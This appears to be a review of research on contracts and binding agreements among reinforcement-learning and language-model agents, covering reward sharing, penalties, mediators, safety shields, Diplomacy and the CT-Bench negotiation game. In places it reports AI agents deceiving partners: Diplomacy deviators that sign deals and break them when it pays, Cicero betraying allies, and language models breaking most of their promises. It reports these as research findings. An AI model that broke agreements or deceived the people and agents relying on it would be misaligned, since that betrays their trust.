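In principle, agents with separate interests cannot beat a single learner that maximises their total reward, because the single learner could copy whatever they do. But it has to search through joint actions, and eight agents with eight actions each have almost 17 million of those. With contracts, each agent had only its own small problem to solve, and its reward encouraged actions that helped the group. The agents' advantage over the single learner therefore reflects the difficulty of joint training as much as the benefits of contracts.

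The designers also helped the agents by writing contracts that penalize eating apples from sparse patches, which they knew ruins the harvest. The agents only had to find the size of the penalty. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that they built the contracts by hand, and they think the way to scale the method up is to learn which features of a game the contracts should cover. The results are weak evidence of how learners would do in a game whose dilemma nobody has diagnosed.

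### Sharing rewards instead of pricing actions

Agents can avoid putting a price on particular actions by sharing their proceeds. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied contracts in which each of n agents keeps a share s of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others:

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (sum of the others' rewards)

The smaller the share of its own reward an agent keeps, the more its payoff depends on how the others do. Willis and colleagues looked for the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains their best action whatever the others do. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. An agent that keeps a share s therefore gains s by defecting and loses 3(1 − s), its cut of what the partner would have received. The two are equal at s = ¾, so each agent has to give away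 slightly more than a quarter. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperation is worth only 2 to the partner, and the limit is ⅔.

This standard is demanding, and it suits learners. If cooperating is best against every possible partner, it stays best while partners are still changing their behaviour. Those changes can slow learning but do not alter what the agent should learn. The 1.5 transfer has the same advantage.

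When everyone shares equally, agents in larger groups need to share more of their rewards. If cooperation gives 3 in total, split evenly among the other agents, each agent can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its own reward, which is 0.6 for three agents and 0.3 for eight. This limit never has to fall below 1/n, because at 1/n each agent receives an equal part of the total and so its interests match the group's.

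Directing payments to particular players, instead of sharing equally, can let each player keep more of its own reward. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games. In one, a player who cooperates gives 1.5 to each of the other two, and in the other, it gives 3 to the next player in a circle. With equal sharing, each player can keep at most 0.6 of its reward in either game. In the circle, each player can instead direct its whole payment to the one player whose cooperation it depends on, and all of them can then keep 0.75. Directing payments doesn't help in the first game, because each player depends on both of the others. Willis and colleagues find the best arrangement with a linear program that requires knowing the payoffs, so agents that are still learning the game could not compute it.

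*SocialJax* (2025) used trial runs with trained agents to look for the smallest sufficient exchange in more complex environments. For each environment, it chose the lowest degree of reward sharing that achieved at least 95% of the best return. Every environment needed some sharing. Two versions of Harvest did well at a sharing ratio of 0.75, while a third, on an open map where restraint is harder, needed a fully common reward.

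Sharing all rewards equally would solve any conflict of interest, but it makes learning harder. If eight agents do this, one that picks an apple worth 1 sees its own reward rise by only ⅛, while the actions of the other seven also move its reward up and down. It struggles to tell which of its own actions helped, and it receives a share even if it does nothing. *SocialJax* describes both problems. They give agents a reason to transfer only as much reward as is needed to resolve the conflict, in addition to their preference for keeping what they earn.

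### Penalties and what agents are willing to promise

In the games above, the agents choose the price and the designers choose the conduct it applies to. In Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' climate model, the experimenters instead fix the penalty, and the four agents choose what to promise. Every year, each agent offers every other agent a level of effort on cutting methane (0, 0.5 or 1) and asks for a level in return. If an agent has accepted several agreements, the most demanding one applies. An agent that falls short pays the same penalty however small the shortfall, and nobody receives the money.

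The table shows the range across three training runs at the medium level of climate damage. The rewards exclude the penalties, and warming is relative to 1900.

| Policy | Collective reward | Peak warming (°C) | Average effort accepted, by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.539 to 1.560 | – |
| Low penalty | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.470 to 1.483 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium penalty | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.467 to 1.473 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
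| High penalty | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.467 to 1.476 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Fixed equal effort | −87.12 | 1.512 | – |

An agent gains very little by free-riding in this model. When one agent reduces its effort while the others keep to the equal-effort policy, its own reward improves from −21.78 to −21.69, and each of the others loses about as much as the free-rider gains. Yet without penalties the learners did worse than equal effort in every run. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues also tested lower and higher climate damages without penalties, and the shortfall grew from about half a unit at low damages to between 15 and 20 units at high damages.

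High penalties ended the violations but made agents promise little, which may be a result of how agents explore. An untrained agent picks its methane effort roughly at random. An agent choosing purely at random would break a promise of 1 two times in three and a promise of 0.5 one time in three, but could never break a promise of 0. The heavier the penalty, the more strongly the agent learns to avoid larger promises before it has learned to keep them. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to start with a low penalty and raise it as the agents become reliable.

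The evidence that high penalties lower the collective reward is weaker than the evidence that they discourage promises. The best high-penalty run scored −85.71, about the same as the runs with lower penalties, so the worse end of the range may come from a single run. Peak warming was also no higher, so the agents apparently kept cutting emissions while promising less. The lost reward may reflect an uneven division of the work, since the cost of effort in the model rises with the square of the effort.

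The experiment tested penalties only at medium damages and for one type of effort. Agents in the comparison without penalties could still make promises, so the experiment does not show what they would have done without any agreements.

### Agreements that spread by imitation

Agents can also learn by copying whoever is doing well. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied when proposing agreements is worthwhile for agents that learn this way. In their model, 100 individuals play single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Each tends to adopt the strategies of those who earn more, and occasionally one switches strategy at random.

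Proposers offer their partner a deal to cooperate, pay a cost ε to arrange it, and refuse to play if the partner declines. Unconditional cooperators accept every deal, and plain defectors decline. Fake committers accept but then defect, and owe the proposer compensation δ. Free-riders cooperate if someone else arranges a deal and defect otherwise, so they benefit from agreements without paying to arrange them.

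Let cooperating cost c and give the partner a benefit b. Two players who cooperate get b − c each, and two who defect get 0. When two proposers meet, only one has to arrange the deal, so the cost is ε/2 each on average. Han and colleagues call strategy A risk-dominant over strategy B if a lone A is more likely to take over a population of Bs than the reverse. In a large population, this holds when A earns more than B in total from one meeting with an A and one with a B. For proposers against free-riders, the condition is

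(b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0

which simplifies to ε < 2(b − c)/3. The same calculation for proposers against fake committers gives δ > c + 3ε/4. With b = 2 and c = 1, arranging a deal must cost less than 0.67. If it costs 0.4, the compensation must exceed 1.3. If victims manage to collect only half the time, it has to be twice as large.

Arranging agreements is therefore worthwhile only if it costs little compared with the gain from cooperation. Above the limit, free-riders take over, followed by plain defectors, and cooperation disappears. Proposers can avoid this by asking partners to split the cost and refusing to play with those who won't. The limit then triples to 2(b − c), and the compensation can be smaller. But a strategy can spread even when it benefits its users little. With b = 2, c = 1 and a shared cost of 1.8, proposers still take over, although each agreement leaves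 them only 0.1 of the gain of 1 from cooperating.

Han and colleagues also compared agreements with a strategy that punishes defectors without any prior deal. At an equally low cost to the enforcer, punishment had to reduce the defector's payoff by about 14 to produce as much cooperation as the agreement model did with a compensation of 4. Punishment did better when the cost of arranging a deal was high and the proposer bore it alone, because free-riders then displaced the proposers, while punishers could contain free-riders by penalising their defections.

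Once the compensation was high enough, raising it further made little difference in this model. That seems to conflict with the climate experiment, where heavy penalties deterred agents. The results probably differ because Han and colleagues' players carry out their strategies without error, so an honest signatory never owes compensation and its size doesn't affect her. A learner that is still exploring can incur penalties by breaking promises it would do better to keep. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a later review of this line of research, does add that penalties should be high enough "but without being too high".

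Mistakes matter more when an agreement covers many rounds. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, found that after a breach, players did best to take revenge by defecting for the remaining rounds. But when players could apologise by giving up some of their payoff, and gave up enough for the apology to be sincere, agreements survived even frequent mistakes. For learning agents, a payment that settles a breach and lets the agreement continue might be safer than a clause that ends it.

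In groups, the result also depends on how many members must sign before an agreement takes effect. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) places players on a grid, where they mostly meet their neighbours. If a few signatures are enough, players who never sign do well by cooperating among themselves and defecting whenever others have formed an agreement. If nearly everyone must sign, agreements seldom form, and players who sign but defect when the agreement does not form have the advantage. At thresholds in between, each type can spread into areas held by the other. Unanimity, which formal contracts require, keeps outsiders from exploiting an agreement but lets any agent block one.

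### Signing and then leaving

Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players leave the game after committing to each other. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. If either player leaves, both get a fixed amount between 0 and 1. Committing has a small cost, and nothing enforces the commitment. The option to leave made players slightly more willing to commit but did not make them cooperate. When committing had any cost, cooperation fell almost to zero, and more players left as the payoff for leaving rose.

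Song and Han then added a reward from an outside institution for players who honour their commitment. Under a strict rule, only those who cooperate receive it. When leaving was worth 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to turn a population of mostly defectors into one of mostly cooperators. Under a flexible rule, everyone who doesn't defect gets the reward, including those who sign and then leave. Some players learned to sign and leave, and they displaced more of the cooperators as the payoff for leaving rose.

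The strict rule therefore produced more cooperation. But when leaving had a high payoff and the budget for rewards was small, the flexible rule led to higher total payoffs because it did not discourage players from leaving. A rule that rewards only cooperation serves the group best when cooperation is its members' best option, so whoever writes the rule has to know in advance whether it is.

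## Agreements that fix or forbid actions

A learning agent sometimes breaks an agreement only because it is still exploring. Under a transfer contract, it pays for the mistake. A program can instead prevent the mistake with an action mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the agent samples its action. The agent then keeps the agreement from the first round, whatever it has learned. If the mask leaves only one action, the agreement fixes what the agent does.

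When an action mask enforces an agreement, agents don't have to learn to comply, but they still have to learn what to agree to. How hard that is depends on who can propose terms, who has to consent and how long the agreement lasts.

### Agreeing on the next move

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies alliances in a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. Players take turns giving one of these chips to another player or throwing one away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a payoff of 1, and tied winners split it. If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie with none and get ⅓ each. If two players give each other their chips, they get ½ each and the third gets nothing.

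Each partner would rather receive than give, however. In a version with one chip each, where the third player throws its chip away, the other two face this game:

| | Player 2 gives to player 1 | Player 2 throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gives to player 2 | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Player 1 throws away | (1, 0) | (⅓, ⅓) |

Whatever its partner does, a player does better by throwing its chip away than by giving it, just as defecting is always better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Three independent learners soon stopped giving. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied another player's actions, the copied player learned to give. The learners could respond to a partner that reciprocated, but they did not learn to reciprocate themselves.

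Hughes and colleagues then added contracts. At every step, each player can name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two players make identical offers, the environment masks all their other actions, so they carry out the promises at once. When two of the three players could sign contracts, they consistently tied for first place and shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and threw away fewer chips as they signed more contracts.

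The payoffs in Gifting always add up to 1, so an alliance creates no value. It takes ⅓ from the outsider and divides it between the signatories. An agreement can therefore work as its signatories intend and still harm someone who had no say in it. Such situations may be common. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions each, and in 54% of them one player could put the other two in a social dilemma by sticking to a fixed policy.

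Agreements can also cover more than one move. In *Distributed Emergent Agreements with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Linhoff-Popien, Belzner and colleagues (2021) trained agents to learn when to sign agreements that define whole policies for them to follow. Schmid (2023) explains in *Dezentrale Marktmechanismen zur Förderung kooperativen Verhaltens in selbstinteressierten Multiagentensystemen* that each agreement is between two agents and fixes both their actions and the resulting payouts while it runs. In a simulated factory with up to 16 agents, the agreements raised the agents' individual returns as well as the total. The individual returns matter because a higher total could hide losses to some agents.

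### Plans that everyone must accept

Zhu and colleagues studied joint plans that need every agent's consent, in what they call Markov commitment games. Each agent learns three policies, one for each stage of a round: proposing its own action, accepting or rejecting the whole plan, and acting if anyone has rejected it. In Gifting, two players have to arrive at the same offer independently. In a Markov commitment game, they only have to accept the proposed plan, but a single refusal cancels it for everyone.

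In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to accept plans in which both players would cooperate or only the partner would, and to reject plans in which they alone would cooperate. A partner that always proposes defection therefore gains nothing from the protocol, because the agent rejects the plan and defects too.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a game with many states. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of squares. For every square an agent has advanced, it earns 1 per time step and the other loses 2. Each agent does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, but if both advance five squares, both lose 5 per step. Agents with joint plans learned to stay where they started and score 0. Independent learners, agents with transfer contracts and agents with a mediator did not.

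These comparisons are weaker evidence about the rival methods than they seem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with MOCA, the two-phase method for transfer contracts, learned to defect, although Christoffersen and colleagues had reported full cooperation with contracts in the same kind of game. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a hand-picked set of contracts and hand-written rules. Joint plans have the advantage of not needing these, since their terms are the actions the agents already have. But the test therefore compared joint plans with transfer contracts that lacked the help their designers normally give them.

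The protocol also worked with more agents. In a public goods game in which contributions grew by half before the players shared them, groups of two, three, five and ten accepted more than 99% of joint plans, and most agents learned to propose contributing. The agents could reject any plan, but they were not purely selfish when proposing one, because each incurred a penalty during training if the resulting plan would leave any agent worse off than the fallback policies would.

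### Diplomacy with binding agreements

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. In each round, they negotiate and then all move at once. A player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal moves per turn, so nobody can compare all possible agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They froze what these agents had learned and added the ability to negotiate.

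Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of agreement between pairs of players, each binding for one turn. A peace contract takes effect if both players propose it, and it forbids either player from moving into the other's territory or helping anyone else do so. The second kind specifies every move the two players will make. Each player can propose one such contract to each of the other players, then chooses one from those it has made or received. A contract binds if both players choose it.

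To find good terms, an agent simulates the next turn under a sample of possible contracts and estimates each side's chance of winning. It favours the contract with the highest value of

(d₁ − d₁⁰)(d₂ − d₂⁰)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two players' chances under the contract and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it. This rule is the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose that one contract raises both players' chances by 4 percentage points and another raises them by 7 and 2. The products are 16 and 14, so the rule picks the even split, although the other contract offers a larger total gain. The agents also take into account that a player could make a deal with somebody else instead. That raises its disagreement payoff, so a player with attractive alternatives gets better terms.

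Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't negotiate. Agents that could make peace contracts won 56% more often. Both advantages grew with the number of players able to negotiate. As in Gifting, the players left out lost what the others gained, since one side's chances of winning can rise only if another's fall.

### When the agreements stop binding

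The rules of Diplomacy allow players to break their promises, and Kramár and colleagues studied agents that do. A simple deviator signs a contract and then plays as if it hadn't. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the agreement and looks for the best way to exploit that. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Two kinds of response made cheating less profitable. Some agents refused to negotiate for the rest of the game with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, though deviators could still have an advantage when few of the other players responded this way. Sanctioning agents went further and responded to a breach by choosing moves that maximised the difference between their own chance of winning and the deviator's. They would therefore accept a lower chance of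 winning if it lowered the deviator's chance by more. Conditional deviators won much less often than sanctioning agents when the sanctioning agents outnumbered them.

A deviator can adapt to sanctions by waiting to break a contract until it has enough to gain and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator to do this and played it against six sanctioning agents. It kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its contracts on exact moves. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents under peace contracts, and 1.0% more often under contracts on exact moves.

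The few breaches came when they were most useful. With peace contracts, the tuned deviator first broke an agreement at turn 82 on average, and games lasted an average of 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, while a typical player wins one game in seven. Some of that success must come from waiting until its rivals were weak, but counting its broken promises would still overstate how trustworthy it was. A binding agreement protects the partner in the few turns when the deviator would otherwise break its promise.

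The sanctioning population is also not fully stable. Punishing others lowers an agent's own payoff, so a learning agent may stop doing it or start breaking agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues found that the population was close to an equilibrium but not at one.

Training for honesty may not be enough either. Meta trained Cicero, which plays Diplomacy against people and exchanges messages with them, to be largely honest. But according to *AI Deception* (2023), Cicero broke deals and betrayed its allies once the alliances no longer helped it win.

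An outside penalty can replace retaliation by the other players. In another version of Gifting, Hughes and colleagues gave players six steps to carry out a promised action and a penalty of 1 if they failed. Early in training, players that still moved at random broke most contracts they signed, so they would learn not to sign any. High penalties may have had the same drawback in the climate model.

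Hughes and colleagues solved the problem by making players sign. At each step, the program picked a random contract for two players who were free to sign and made each offer it with a probability of at least one half. The players learned to sign contracts first to throw chips away together and later to exchange them. They still gave fewer chips than under the mask, probably because they did not always keep the contracts. As with MOCA, the agents learned the value of voluntary agreements partly from agreements they had not chosen.

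### Signing over the decision

Agents can also let a mediator set the terms. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) gives each agent an extra action that lets a mediator choose its next move. The mediator's policy depends on which agents have delegated to it. Each agent decides individually, so if one refuses, the mediator can still act for the others.

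In its simplest form, the mediator learns to maximise the total reward of the agents that have signed over to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned the same rule that was built into the flexible lawyer in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example. If both agents signed, it cooperated for each of them 98% of the time, and if only one did, it cooperated about 1% of the time. The agents had no reason to stay out, and each signed over about 96% of the time.

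The simple mediator can fail to attract everyone when there are three players. Suppose each player has one unit to contribute, and the contributions are doubled and split equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains a net 1. If only two contribute, they each gain a net ⅓ and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that contributes for its members whenever it has at least two therefore attracts only two, because the third player does better outside.

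Ivanov and colleagues prevent this with two constraints. An agent that joins must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out, and an agent that stays out must not expect more than it would get by joining. In this game, the mediator can satisfy both by contributing three-quarters of the time when it has two members. The outsider then expects ¾ × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The two members' expected gain falls from ⅓ to ¼, but that only matters if the third player stays out. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.774 when it had two members and 0.996 when it had three.

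The constraints mattered most in large groups. The table shows the average reward on a scale where 0 is the reward when nobody contributes and 1 is the reward when everyone does.

| Players | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The constraints enter training as weights on the agents' rewards. When the mediator chooses a move for agent i, it maximises

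(sum of the members' rewards) + λᵢ·rᵢ − (sum of μⱼ·rⱼ over each outsider j)

The weight λᵢ grows while agent i would do better outside, so the mediator gives agent i's interests higher priority. The weight μⱼ grows while outsider j does better than it would inside, so the mediator helps j less. The method assumes only that agents become more likely to take actions that benefit them.

These constraints give agents a reason to sign, but they do not guarantee a fair split. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection pays each agent 1 and mutual cooperation pays each 2. The second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and the second nothing. The simple mediator chose the sacrifice because it has the highest total payoff, and the second agent almost never signed.

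With the constraints, both agents nearly always signed, and the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, for an expected payoff of about 3.2 to the first agent and 1.2 to the second. More than nine-tenths of the gain goes to the first agent, although both had the same disagreement payoff and neither made any demands. The split is uneven because the mediator seeks the largest total payoff that the second agent will accept. Ivanov and colleagues call the mediator fair because committed agents do at least as well as they would alone, but a mediator can meet that standard while always asking the same agent to make the sacrifice.

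Mediators have also had mixed results outside their designers' experiments. When Zhu and colleagues ran the published code on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simple mediator came second to joint plans, and the mediator with constraints did not settle on either cooperation or defection.

### How long an agreement needs to last

Some bargains are impossible if each agreement covers only one round. Zhu and colleagues give this example:

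| | Agent 2 plays A₁ | Agent 2 plays A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A₁ | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Agent 1 plays A₂ | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |

Each agent does better with A₂ whatever the other plays, so both play it and get 0. No agreement about a single round can make both better off, since one can gain only if the other loses 1. But if they take turns, each earns 1 every two rounds, or 8 over the 16 rounds of the experiment if future rewards count in full. The agents learned to alternate once they could commit to several rounds at a time.

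Ivanov and colleagues varied the length of the commitment in a two-round game. Mutual cooperation pays the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 in the first round, then pays each agent 2 in the second round. Mutual defection always pays 0. When the agents could decide separately in each round, the first agent signed over control only 1% of the time in the first round. When one decision covered both rounds, it signed over control 99% of the time, because cooperating in both rounds pays it a total of 1, while defecting pays 0.

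They also tested a ten-round version of the public goods game, in which three players can contribute half of what they own in each round and keep the proceeds. If all three contribute every time, each player's holdings grow by half per round and reach about 58 times their original size. A player that never contributes while the other two always do ends up with only about 16 times what it started with. But in any single round where all three own the same amount, not contributing multiplies a player's holdings by 1.67 instead of 1.5.

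When players could leave the mediator after each round, the simple mediator achieved a reward of 0.145 on the same scale as before, and the one with constraints achieved 0.478. When players had to commit to the mediator for all ten rounds or none, the rewards were 0.963 and 0.986. The constraints made little difference in this case because the longer commitment had already removed the temptation to leave for a single round.

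All these results favour longer commitments, but long commitments had little downside in these games. The payoff rules stayed the same throughout, and the agents played the same game many times before their final performance was measured, so they faced no unexpected changes after signing.

### Permissions that depend on promises

Safety rules often forbid combinations of actions. Two robots may each be allowed to enter a narrow passage, but not at the same time. A program called a shield can enforce such a rule by masking unsafe actions during both training and use. A central shield can check the robots' joint action. If each robot has its own shield and the shields can't communicate, each shield needs its own set of permitted actions.

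*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how separate permissions can rule out the best team behaviour. Suppose two robots can each enter a passage or wait, and it is unsafe only if both enter. The team gets the most reward when only the first robot enters. But neither robot's shield can allow it to enter, because the other robot might enter too. Both robots therefore have to wait forever, even though it would be safe for the first to enter alone.

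Separate permissions allow every combination of the permitted actions, so if both robots may choose 0 (wait) or 1 (enter), the unsafe outcome (1, 1) is possible. If the second robot promises to wait, the first can safely choose either action, and the team can reach (1, 0). The agreement takes away the second robot's freedom to enter, which it couldn't have used under separate permissions anyway, and gives the first an action it didn't have before.

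Promises like this can become circular when each agent's permissions depend on what the others have promised. Adalat and colleagues avoid the problem by checking all the promises together. A program first confirms that the promises are enough to guarantee the safety rule. It then starts with all situations in which nobody has broken a promise. It repeatedly removes any situation in which no set of permissions, with at least one action for each agent, would keep the agents within the remaining situations, until there are none left to remove. If the starting situation is still there, the promises are safe, and the program turns them into a mask for each agent.

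One program searches for safe contracts before training begins, and another chooses among them during training. The second program treats each contract like one of the slot machines described earlier. It uses a contract for five or ten episodes, records the team's reward, and favours contracts that have done well recently or that it has seldom tried. Old results count for less because the agents are still improving. Contracts change only between episodes, so the guarantee holds throughout training, even while the agents' policies are poor. The agents neither propose the contracts nor consent to them, which works because they are a team with a shared goal. Self-interested agents might reasonably object to being the one that always waits.

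In one of the six test environments, two agents can hold doors open by standing on pressure plates, while a third, the runner, has to pass through the doors to reach a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. With separate permissions, the runner cannot enter a doorway, because a door-holder might walk away. Once the door-holders have promised to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's mask lets it through.

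In three of the environments, including this one, no set of separate permissions could enforce the chosen rule from the start. In the other three, the learners with contracts earned more than independent learners with ordinary shields, and their rewards approached those of a shielded central controller that chose everyone's actions. The agents could not use such a controller in practice because they had to act separately.

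For a line of cars that had to keep a safe distance from each other, the program checked 12,001 candidates and found 22 that were safe. For the doors, it checked only two and kept one, which left nothing to choose during training. The designers also supplied the vocabulary for the promises, such as whether a door-holder has left its plate, and a model of the environment. The guarantee holds only if that model is accurate. As with the hand-built transfer contracts, the designers had already worked out much of what the agents needed to agree on.

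### How much of the learned policy survives

A mask that forbids some actions leaves the rest of the policy intact. In Diplomacy, Kramár and colleagues give the forbidden actions a probability of zero and scale up the others:

π′(a) = π(a) / (sum of π over all permitted actions)

Suppose an agent would attack its partner with probability 0.5, attack someone else with probability 0.3 and stay put with probability 0.2. A peace contract forbids attacking the partner, so the other two probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4, in the same ratio as before. A contract on exact moves would instead commit the agent to a single action.

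The agreements in this section differ in what they leave to the agent:

| Agreement | Who must consent | How long it binds | What the agent's own policy still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance in Gifting | Both partners | One exchange | Whom to make offers to, and what to offer |
| Emergent agreement in the factory | Both partners | The contract's term | When to sign |
| Joint plan | Everyone | One round, or several | What to propose and accept, and the action if anyone refuses |
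| Exact moves in Diplomacy | Both partners | One turn | Nothing that turn, once signed |
| Peace in Diplomacy | Both partners | One turn | Every move except those against the partner |
| Mediator | Each agent for itself | One round, or several | Whether to sign over, and the action if it doesn't |
| Contract with shields | Nobody | At least one episode | Which of the permitted actions to take |

An agreement that restricts agents more can work better than one that restricts them less. In Diplomacy, contracts on exact moves gave agents a larger advantage than peace contracts, probably because units are much stronger when they support each other, which takes precise coordination. Kramár and colleagues caution that forbidding a different set of moves might have worked better than peace. Adalat and colleagues note that a shield's action mask can permit many poor actions and still exclude the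 best one, while a stricter mask may make it easier for agents to learn to coordinate. They therefore choose contracts by the team's reward, regardless of how many actions each one permits.

How much of its own policy an agent can still follow matters more when something unexpected happens. If a third player attacks, an agent under a peace contract can defend itself as long as it stays out of its partner's territory, but an agent that has agreed on exact moves must carry them out. In Diplomacy this difference lasts only one turn, after which both agents are free to respond.

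## Contracts that language-model agents write for themselves

Language models can negotiate in ordinary words, so they don't need a designer to draw up a menu of contracts. In the experiments below, their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. An agent still adapts during a game, because it reads the rules, the moves so far and the conversation before each decision, but it carries nothing over to the next game. An override here means that a contract determines a move in place of the judgement the agent has formed during the game. Either a program carries out the agreed move whatever the agent's current judgement, or the agent defers to the contract although nothing forces it to.

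Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025, and none of the experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### A board game about keeping promises

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, by Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, introduces a game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. The start and goal are green, and the other squares are half red and half blue. Red begins with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise. The shortest route takes six moves, so the pair can score at most 140 points, or 70 each.

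In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can refuse when the time comes. Paying lowers a player's score by 5 points, while a partner that gets stuck loses its whole score. A player that no longer needs help is 5 points better off if it breaks its promise.

On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help. Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B) each played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish.

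Before the first move, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues compared three types:

- A coded tile contract lists which player pays for which squares. Another language model, the judge, turns the conversation into this list, and both players must approve it. The program then moves the chips automatically, and a player that lacks a promised chip scores zero.
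- A natural-language tile contract is the conversation itself. The judge rereads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- A points contract promises the other player up to 20 points if one reaches the goal. It is a transfer contract, so it leaves players free to break their other promises.

These are the averages over all boards and models:

| | No contract | Points | Natural-language tiles | Coded tiles |
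|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Games in which both finished | 60% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
| Negotiations that produced a contract | – | 92% | 87% | 80% |

### Who gained from the coded contracts

Nearly all of the improvement came from three models. With coded contracts, the joint reward rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1, from 0.66 to 0.90 for Qwen-3-235B and from 0.52 to 0.82 for Qwen-3-30B. The other three had scored at least 0.84 without a contract, and their scores changed by no more than 0.02. In a version of the game where players swap chips immediately, coded contracts raised the average only from 0.81 to 0.84. Both results suggest that coded contracts helped mainly by replacing unreliable promises. Points contracts did much less to prevent broken promises. Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises without a contract and 86%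 with a points contract.

Games between different models show the same effect. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each player needs the other. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises. It typically used GPT-4.1's help to finish and then stopped cooperating, so it averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 3.2. Coded contracts, which neither model could break, raised the averages to 65.2 for Qwen and 48.5 for GPT-4.1.

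On the boards where only Blue needs help, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. Each player's prompt describes both players' best routes, so Blue's weakness is in bargaining rather than knowledge. In 49% of the tile contracts on these boards, the two players supplied the chips for equal numbers of squares. An even swap lets Blue finish, but Red gives up as many chips as it saves.

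A points contract can reward Red for helping Blue. On one board, Blue needed one red chip, and Red got Blue to promise it 18 points if Blue reached the goal. If Red supplies the chip and both finish in six moves, Red gets 83 points and Blue gets 57, instead of 70 and 0. Such bargains were rare. Both players beat what they could have scored alone on 10% of these boards with points contracts, 6% with coded tile contracts and none without a contract.

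### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

On boards where each player needs the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded tile contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. Wyse and colleagues think that agents relied too heavily on natural-language contracts that didn't cover everything they needed.

The trading figures fit this explanation. Both kinds of tile contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four chips from each other. With coded contracts, players proposed an average of 3.0 further trading arrangements per game and accepted 1.4. With natural-language contracts, they proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. These numbers don't translate directly into chips, because an arrangement can cover several moves and players can break it. Still, players with natural-language contracts proposed and accepted only about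 half as many arrangements to close a gap of the same size.

The reasons agents gave for declining to trade are weaker evidence. They cited the contract in most refusals, whether it was written in natural language (94%) or code (74%), and the reason a model gives may not be what caused its decision.

Comparing models offers a better test. If contracts discourage useful trading, they should do the most harm to models that trade well without them. Wyse and colleagues report the average score per player on these 20 boards for three of the models playing against themselves:

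| Model | No contract | Points | Natural-language tiles | Coded tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 39.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

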